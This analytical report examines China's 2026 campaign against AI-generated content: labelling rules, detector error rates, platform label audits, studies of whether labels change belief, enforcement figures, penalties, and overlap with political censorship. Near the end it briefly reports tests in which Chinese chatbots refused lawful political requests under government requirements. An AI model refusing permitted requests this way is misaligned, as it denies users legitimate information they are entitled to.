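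Labels are even less informative about quality. The couple with 5,000 partner accounts could label every article correctly and still fill the platforms with swill, while a well-made AI documentary would carry the same label.

### How often a detector is wrong

Platforms need detection software for files that have neither an embedded label nor a declaration. As with the count of AI-made rumours, a small error rate can produce many wrong flags. In the hypothetical cases below, people made 900,000 posts, AI generated as many as 100,000 more, and the detector caught 90% of the AI posts.

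The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends heavily on how often it flags human posts and how common AI posts are among those it checks.

| Illustrative case | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 AI posts, 10% of human posts wrongly flagged | 90,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 AI posts, 1% of human posts wrongly flagged | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
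| Only 10,000 AI posts left to find, 10% wrongly flagged | 9,000 | 90,000 | 91% |

The bottom row shows what could happen if the rest of the system worked well. Embedded labels and honest declarations would already have identified 90,000 of the AI posts, so the detector would have to find the other 10,000 among 900,000 human posts. As more people and companies comply, a "suspected" label becomes less likely to be correct, unless detectors also improve.

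Xia Zhihua told Zhejiang Daily that accuracy was over 90%, which is close to the figure in the top row, where the detector classifies 900,000 of the million posts correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would also classify 900,000 correctly, because that many posts are human. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the rate of false flags, which the newspaper doesn't give. Today's best detectors may wrongly flag far fewer than 10% of human posts.

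Xia suggested labelling undeclared posts as "suspected" AI content or asking the uploader to confirm whether they used AI. Asking first would spare photographers a public label on real photos, but dishonest users would deny using AI.

In February 2026 Xiaohongshu announced that it would limit the reach of AI posts that users hadn't declared. *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026) connects the decision to complaints about realistic fakes from a new ByteDance video model. The app also labels posts that its own software identifies as AI-generated, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). If the software mistakes a painter's work for AI, the painter could lose both credit and audience.

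China's rules forbid improper labelling that harms others but don't set up an appeal procedure. Such procedures are rare elsewhere too. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their own work was mislabelled as AI. YouTube has since introduced a detection system whose labels creators can remove themselves.

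### The European Union's version

The EU's AI Act has required AI companies to put machine-readable marks on generated content since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. People and firms that use AI professionally must visibly disclose deepfakes, which are realistic AI images, sound or video that could pass as authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The reporter's checked flood report would therefore need no visible label in the EU. The EU exempts ordinary edits, such as spelling corrections, and purely personal use, whereas China expects every user to declare AI content. China also requires platforms to check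 files and label them. The EU's Digital Services Act only lists labelling among the measures that very large platforms could take against serious risks, though official guidance strongly encourages it. The EU's penalties are more specific than China's. Companies that break the marking rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's common technical standards were still unfinished when the grace period ended, according to iFeng's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). China's mandatory standard, by contrast, took effect on the same day as its labelling rules.

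### How much content gets a label

Xinhua reported that in the first four months of China's labelling rules, the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion items and leading social platforms labelled more than 220 million. The platforms' total is about 0.15% of the AI services' total. Most of the 150 billion items were probably chatbot answers that nobody posted, so the gap doesn't show how many labels were lost. Neither number measures compliance, because nobody has counted the items that should have had a label and didn't.

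According to the same report, researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found that the time needed to trace responsibility in one cross-border fake news case fell from 72 hours to 12. An embedded record may plausibly speed up tracing, but a single case is weak evidence of a general improvement.

Independent audits have concentrated on Western platforms. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten popular generators, uploaded them, and checked for automatic labels a day later. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17.

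Standard tools could read signals in 15 of the 17 files, so a lack of better detection software wasn't the main problem. The platforms often failed to recognise each other's generators. Kling, a Chinese video generator, added both metadata and a visible watermark, but the platforms labelled only one of its seven uploads. When the researchers downloaded some of the posts, they found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still read. China's campaign was right to treat recognition between platforms as a separate problem, since an embedded label is of little use if the next platform ignores or deletes it.

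Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected more than 10,000 public posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Among the 400 found with keywords such as "flood" and "war", they identified 43 deepfakes, and only 14 of these (33%) carried a platform label. The sample is small, and the researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes. But the result is worrying because fakes about these subjects can do the most harm. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

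Some creators had marked the picture itself, but not always clearly. Of 31 such posts, 14 had only the small symbol of Google's Gemini model in a corner. That wouldn't count as a visible label under the Chinese standard, which requires words.

Labelling has probably improved. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes an earlier test in which a journalist posted more than 200 AI images and videos on five platforms. Instagram labelled 14% of them, compared with 82% in the later test. The two tests used different generators and the later one was much smaller, so the real improvement could be smaller than these figures suggest. Douyin and Xiaohongshu might not score the same, since Chinese law gives them a much more direct duty to check.

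### Do labels change what people believe or share?

Wang Hao thinks nobody would have believed in his Maybach if he had posted the video a month later. Experiments on labels have had more mixed results.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested how a nationally representative sample of British adults responded to descriptions of a policy. People judged the same information less accurate and were less interested in it when it carried an AI label. The label did not significantly affect their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation.

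An American experiment found even less effect from labels. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 people read AI-written arguments about public policies, which moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the text, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how far the text persuaded people, how accurate they thought it was, or whether they would share it. The word "expert" may have made the AI label sound like a recommendation, unlike the plain labels used in China.

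Both studies used written arguments, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote them. A label ought to matter more on a video, because an AI-made clip of a collapsing bridge is no evidence that the bridge fell. *Labeling AI-generated media online* tested labels on social media posts and found that an "AI-Generated" label affected what people believed but had almost no effect on whether they said they would share the post. Three labels that didn't mention AI reduced sharing in the first of its two experiments, though the effects were generally smaller in the second.

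Participants in all these studies reported what they would do, but people scrolling on a phone may pay less attention to a label than people filling in a survey. The Xi'an Jiaotong team said that users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the Chinese rules took effect. Xinhua doesn't explain how the team measured this or separated the effect of labels from the effect of a year of news about AI fakes. More scepticism isn't always good, since research reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues suggests that labels can reduce belief in true claims and increase belief in misleading posts that aren't labelled.

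For a fabricated disaster, a warning that the event never happened would probably be more effective than a label saying the content was made with AI. The medical review cites an experiment with 1,393 people in which a prompt to think about accuracy reduced their intention to share health misinformation. A general prompt doesn't require the platform to decide what is true, and it could appear on the Jilin livestream as well as on an AI video. A specific warning would be stronger, but someone would first have to check the claim, which the labelling rules don't require platforms to do.

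## How the campaign was enforced and what its figures show

The platforms did most of the campaign's checking. In April, the CAC told local internet offices to meet their "territorial management responsibilities" (GMT8 Press's translation) and make websites inspect and correct themselves. "Territorial" means that an office is responsible for the companies in its province, wherever their users live. If someone in Gansu posts about a fake flood on Douyin, the Gansu police may pursue the poster, but the Beijing internet office deals with Douyin.

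A few offices therefore had most of the work. In January 2026 Beijing had about 30% of the country's filed AI models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Six of the ten social platforms that the CAC credited in September (Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo, Baidu, Zhihu and Douban) are also based there. Of the other four, Bilibili and Xiaohongshu are based in Shanghai, Tencent in Guangdong, and Taobao in Zhejiang.

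### From the order to the deleted video

In September the CAC reported that the ten platforms had enlarged their libraries of faces, voiceprints and known violations. If someone posts a fake video on Xiaohongshu in which a film star recommends a face cream, software checks it first and can compare it with these libraries. The software can block a clear match at once and pass a doubtful one to a moderator. Law describes the same division of work in China's political censorship, where software scans everything first and people make the final decision in ambiguous cases.

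A face library can identify a star but not determine whether the star agreed to appear. A licensed digital double or a genuine advertisement would match just as well as a fake, so the platform also needs a record of permissions or has to ask whether permission was given.

If the video gets through, a viewer can report it. On 12 June, six weeks into the campaign, the CAC's reporting centre announced a special section for AI abuses, which takes reports by phone, website and app. The announcement on Xinhuanet (新华网) lists all fourteen headings, including the two missing from the later statements: 滥用AI技术开展违法违规活动 (misusing AI for illegal activities) and 开源模型安全管理不到位 (poor safety management of open-source models). Some of the fourteen are harder for the public to report than others, since an undressing app is easy to spot but few people outside a company know what is in its training data. The CAC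 mentioned the reporting section again in July but did not give the number of reports.

The platform then deletes the video and decides what to do with the account. The CAC names a few such accounts in its published warnings. The September statement on 新华网 lists 23 accounts, about one in every 2,100 penalised in stage two, along with the four services that hosted obscene AI characters. No heading has two accounts from the same platform, so the CAC seems to have picked the cases to cover the big platforms evenly. They are a poor guide to where the abuse was worst or what a typical case looked like.

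### Five provinces compared

The CAC described the work of five provincial-level offices in its two statements.

| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Combined platforms' self-inspection with routine patrols, automated screening and checks on leads; took down offending apps and accounts | Had platforms upgrade their review and catch new variants of banned content |
| Shanghai | Set requirements by type of platform; had platforms improve reporting channels and publish notices | Pressed platforms to inspect themselves; issued a "knowledge pack" on AI risks for the public |
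| Zhejiang | Ordered fixes to models' review abilities, training data and defences against poisoning | Advised major platforms one by one; penalised AI apps with serious problems |
| Jiangsu | Opened its own reporting channel for five kinds of abuse, including data poisoning and missing labels | Not mentioned |
| Guangdong | Coordinated several departments; used automated patrols, human review, site visits and summonses | Held meetings with major platforms; followed up faults in individual apps |

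Zhejiang's approach was the most technical, perhaps because Alibaba and DeepSeek are both in its capital, Hangzhou. It included frequent "regression testing", in which a company repeats the same tests after every change to check that a new fix hasn't broken an old one. This is sensible for chatbots, since adjusting a filter to block one request can let another through. Jiangsu, which has none of the ten platforms, relied more on the public.

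The table shows only what the CAC chose to mention, so a blank doesn't mean that an office did nothing. Nearly every entry records what an office did rather than what resulted, so the table doesn't show whether Guangdong's site visits worked better than Shanghai's notices.

Shanghai published some results, which show that its platforms removed more than 1.74 million items and penalised over 4,200 accounts between late June and late July, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). These figures cover about half as much time as the national totals for stage two, and equal 31% of the items removed but only 9% of the accounts penalised. Shanghai's platforms removed about 414 items for each account they penalised, compared with 114 nationally.

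They may have been more reluctant to punish users, but the offices may also have counted differently. Xiaohongshu blocked 130,000 AI-hosted accounts, about 30 times Shanghai's figure for all its platforms combined. Either the app blocked nearly all of them outside those weeks, or Shanghai's office doesn't count such accounts as penalised.

### What the companies did

In stage one, the CAC mostly credited safeguards inside AI services, such as Zhipu's review model and DeepSeek's search for anomalies in its data. In stage two, it turned to the places where people find apps and content. The app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo tightened their entry rules for developers and retested samples of the apps they already carried. Retesting matters because a companion app's characters run on the company's servers, so the company can make them more explicit after the app passes inspection, without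 sending the store a new version.

According to the CAC, the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot checked their source material more strictly and limited their output. The social platforms introduced new tools, including a system for policing faces in real time. They also published 46 notices about their clean-ups, an average of fewer than five each if only the ten named platforms are counted.

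All this comes from the regulator, which had presumably heard much of it from the companies. It may well be true, but it includes no measurements. An app store could, for example, test 500 AI apps before and after tightening its rules and publish how many offered a banned service each time. Without evidence like that, readers can't tell whether a new safeguard works.

### Penalties

The Cybersecurity Law, as amended on 1 January 2026, sets the heaviest fines available. It requires platforms to stop and delete information that Chinese law bans, so the fines don't cover content that is lawful but dull, such as ordinary swill. A platform that fails to comply faces a warning, public criticism or a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. If it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, the fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan, and officials can suspend the business, close the site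 or app, or revoke its licence. For especially serious consequences, the maximum is 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), plus up to 1 million yuan for each manager responsible. Before the amendment, the maximum fine for a company was 500,000 yuan.

Even 10 million yuan is a small sum for ByteDance or Tencent, though it could put a start-up out of business. Suspension or removal from the app stores is a more serious threat to the large companies. The amended law also refers officials to the general leniency rules, which favour offenders who undo the harm on their own initiative. That gives platforms a reason to take self-inspection seriously.

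The CAC named more than 20 companies and products in its July and September statements, all for good work. It did not name any company it had punished, and it blanked out most of the names of the four services in the September cases.

ByteDance is the closest thing to a named offender, though its labelling case came just before the campaign began. Jiang's *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (2026) reports that the CAC found three ByteDance products had violated both the Cybersecurity Law and the labelling rules. The authorities gave no details of the penalties, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026), so it is unclear whether anyone was fined. By September the CAC was praising two other ByteDance products, Douyin and Doubao.

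The CAC's September results also give no figure for MCNs, the agencies that manage large numbers of online creators, though they do give one for accounts. The CAC had announced in April that it would penalise MCNs, and in July it again promised tougher action against organisations. The gap is significant because losing a few accounts barely hurts a large operator.

### What a user can do about a mistake

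A company that disagrees with an official penalty can ask for an administrative review within 60 days or sue within six months. A user whose account a platform has closed usually has less recourse. If the platform acted under its user agreement, the user has no official decision to challenge, even if the campaign was the only reason for the closure.

The user can first appeal to the platform. The deep synthesis rules require providers of these services to offer an appeal channel and publish a deadline for replying. The user can then sue for breach of contract, but these contracts tend to give the platform a lot of discretion. A creator with 200,000 followers might think a lawsuit worthwhile, but someone whose account earns 33 yuan a month won't, nor will most people who have lost a single video.

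### The totals

The table compares the two stages of the 2026 campaign with the first stage of the 2025 campaign. The 2025 figures are from The Star, and the 2026 figures are from the CAC's July statement on 新华网 and its September statement. All figures except the number of data sets are rounded down.

| | 2025, stage one | 2026, stage one | 2026, stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 20 June 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
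| AI products, sites and apps | 3,500 | 14,000 | 2,400 |
| Items removed | 960,000 | 6 million | 5.61 million |
| Accounts | 3,700 | 26,000 | 49,000 |
| AI goods taken off sale | Not given | 1,300 | Not given |
| Open-source data sets removed | Not given | 9 | Not given |

Xinhua's English report in September mistakenly gave 5.61 million items as the result of the nationwide campaign and didn't mention that there were two stages. The September figures for items and products must cover stage two alone, because both are lower than the 6 million items and 14,000 products the CAC had already counted by July. The title and first sentence of the Chinese statement also refer to stage two.

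The two stages total about 11.6 million items, 75,000 accounts and 16,400 products, sites and apps. The English report includes less than half of the items and about a seventh of the products, sites and apps. The combined totals are approximate because an account that platforms penalised in both stages would count twice. The two counts may also overlap by a week or so, since Shanghai dated stage two from late June.

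Oddly, stage one, on AI services, produced more deletions than stage two, on content. Platforms removed roughly 90,000 items a day in the first stage and somewhat over 80,000 a day in the second, if that stage ran from late June. Platforms may delete a fairly steady quantity of AI content all year and have reported whatever they deleted in each period. If so, they would have deleted much of the 11.6 million items without any campaign. But AI services may also have purged large stores of old material in stage one, and the CAC doesn't separate such purges from routine deletions.

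English translations can also overstate what the authorities did. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that the authorities removed all 14,000 products and shut down 26,000 accounts. The CAC's verb is 处置, "dealt with", which can also cover a warning, a temporary ban or an order to fix a fault. Some of the 14,000 products are probably still on sale with a filing number and a proper label. The Star's report that 3,700 accounts "were shut down" in 2025 may have the same flaw.

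### Why the figures rose so much in a year

Between the first stages of 2025 and 2026, the number of products quadrupled, items rose about sixfold and accounts sevenfold. Part of the increase is due to the longer period covered, about 67 days in 2026 compared with about 51 in 2025. Per day, products tripled, while items and accounts each rose about fivefold.

That still leaves a large increase, which several things could have caused. People were making far more AI content in 2026, with better tools. The labelling rules took effect between the two campaigns, which created a new kind of violation and made AI content easier to find. The CAC had also widened its list to include data poisoning and open-source models, and platforms had learned from the first campaign what to count. The figures don't distinguish between these causes, so they don't show that enforcement became five times as strict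 or the problem five times as bad.

### What the totals leave out

The campaign's figures leave out the most important number, the total amount of AI content. The leading social platforms labelled 220 million items in the first four months of the labelling rules, or about 110 million every two months. Stage two's 5.61 million removals equal about 5% of that two-month figure. This comparison is rough, because many of the removed items presumably had no label and people have probably posted more since. If swill and fakes doubled over the summer, users would have seen more of them in September than in May despite the removals.

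The seven headings of stage two also share one total, so the 5.61 million could be mostly vulgar pictures, mostly fake disasters or mostly copies of a few advertisements. On 6 November, 新华网 carried the CAC's results for a later action against impersonation of famous people alone, with 47,000 items removed and 3,961 accounts penalised. That is about 12 items per account, compared with 114 in stage two. Impersonators probably post less than bulk producers, who probably account for most of the stage two total.

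The figures also don't include wrongful removals. If platforms were wrong about only 2% of the items in stage two, they deleted more than 110,000 that should have stayed up. The real rate could be higher or lower, and wrongly deleting reports about a flood is much more serious than deleting duplicate cat videos. Platforms could publish some data on these errors. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many decisions they reversed after complaints and how often their automated systems are likely to be wrong.

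The totals also don't show how much deleted material was reposted. Beijing's office told platforms to catch "new variants", which suggests that people were altering deleted material and posting it again. If a seller uploads the same fake advertisement 50 times and the platform deletes it 50 times, the total rises by 50 but viewers may be no better off. A platform that stopped the seller from opening new accounts would do more good but report fewer deletions, so counting deletions rewards the less effective approach.

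A better measure would be the share of views that go to bad content. YouTube publishes such an estimate, based on a sample of views that reviewers check against its rules. If reviewers checked 10,000 random views on Douyin and found AI fakes in 200 of them, the true share would very probably be between 1.7% and 2.3%. Repeating the check after the campaign and again six months later would show whether the share had fallen and stayed down. The reviewers would still have to recognise the fakes, but they could spend much longer on each video than a moderator can.

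### Do short campaigns have lasting effects?

The best Chinese evidence on this comes from air pollution, because outsiders can check official figures against satellite data. In *The Promise of Beijing*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied the factory closures and traffic limits that China used to clean the capital's air for the 2008 Olympics. The air improved during the Games and for a while afterwards, but much of the gain had disappeared by October 2009. In *"Political Blue Sky" in Fog and Haze Governance*, Shi, Guo and Chen (2016) also found that air quality in Chinese cities improved during the annual meetings of local legislatures, then became worse than usual afterwards.

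In *Implementation of Chinese Environmental Law* (2006), van Rooij argues that enforcement campaigns can push local officials to act against polluters they normally leave alone, though the improvement is hard to sustain.

A swill producer can wait out a campaign more easily than a factory can. The couple who made 2 million yuan a year would lose about 670,000 yuan by stopping for four months, and could restart with the same software the day after the campaign ended. They could also keep running the accounts that best followed the rules. The Qinglang series runs every year, so an experienced operator can plan for it.

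However, some of what the campaign produced remains after it ends. A platform that has built a library of cloned voices has little reason to delete it in September. The 2025 campaign also overlapped with preparations for the permanent labelling rules. This differs from the Olympics, after which the factories reopened and the cars came back.

Both the abuse and the enforcement continued after August, which fits both views. The CAC's November cases include an account that used AI to show a public figure in vulgar dances and intimate scenes, almost exactly the conduct the CAC had punished in September. Other accounts faked celebrities' endorsements or spread a rumour that a well-known person had Alzheimer's disease. The broadcasting regulator and Weixin were still removing altered classics in the autumn, and the police published new cases of AI-made rumours in November.

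The CAC targeted impersonation, rumours, pornography and missing labels in 2025 and again in 2026, which suggests that the first campaign had limited effects. These problems might have been much worse without it. Testing that would require comparing platforms or provinces that enforced the campaign strictly with others that didn't, which is difficult when a campaign starts everywhere on the same day.

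### The same filters and political speech

Critics outside China mainly object that platforms also use these moderation systems on political speech. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, gives an example from September 2025, when a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of "150 years old" spiked on Chinese social media, and platforms then suppressed it, although the conversation was genuine and no AI-made content was involved. One WeChat user reported that his private joke about immortality disappeared from his phone and never reached his colleague.

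Law lists WeChat, Weibo and Douyin among the platforms that use AI to censor. In September, the CAC credited Weibo, Douyin and WeChat's owner, Tencent, with improving their detection. Those improvements could easily help with censorship too, because a system that recognises a known fake by its digital fingerprint will recognise protest footage the same way once somebody adds it to the library.

A leaked data set described by Global Voices gives some evidence of what such systems look for. The 300-gigabyte set contains 133,000 pieces of content and instructions for a language model to sort and rank sensitive material. Its 38 categories range from sport and culture to politically contentious subjects, and its main purpose seems to be classifying content related to public opinion. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, said that a model trained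 on such instructions would make information control much more efficient and precise. Nobody knows who made the data set, so it isn't proof of what any particular platform does.

Better software won't necessarily catch all dissent. Law describes an "authoritarian data problem" in which people who fear censorship say less and speak in code, leaving the censors' software with fewer examples to learn from. Posts from foreign sites help only partly, since people there write differently. The problem is much smaller for swill, because its producers keep publishing and platforms can collect as many examples as they need. The same technology may therefore work better against article farms than against people who keep inventing puns to discuss forbidden subjects.

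Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) argues that, besides censoring media and platforms, the government increasingly builds political requirements into the design and operation of AI systems. The tests in which Chinese chatbots refused lawful political requests support this, at least for the services people use in China.

When the CAC opened the reporting section in June, it said it aimed to regulate AI services, help the industry develop in a healthy way and protect citizens' lawful rights. In September it added that it wanted to keep a good environment for AI innovation. This official justification has some merit. A woman whose colleague has made a fake nude of her needs a platform that can find and delete every copy, and a customer cheated by a digital doctor has a fair claim to protection. Platforms in democracies also use fingerprints and automated filters, for instance against spam and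 images of child abuse.

But this justifies having the tools, while the critics object to who decides what they remove. None of the 23 accounts in the September cases was plainly political. That is weak evidence that the campaign spared political speech, because the CAC chose the cases and its heading on false information includes rumours about politics and public policy. A breakdown of the 5.61 million items by heading would help a little, although a moderator could still have filed a true report of a protest under "false information". Independent researchers would need to examine a random sample of the deleted posts to rule that out.
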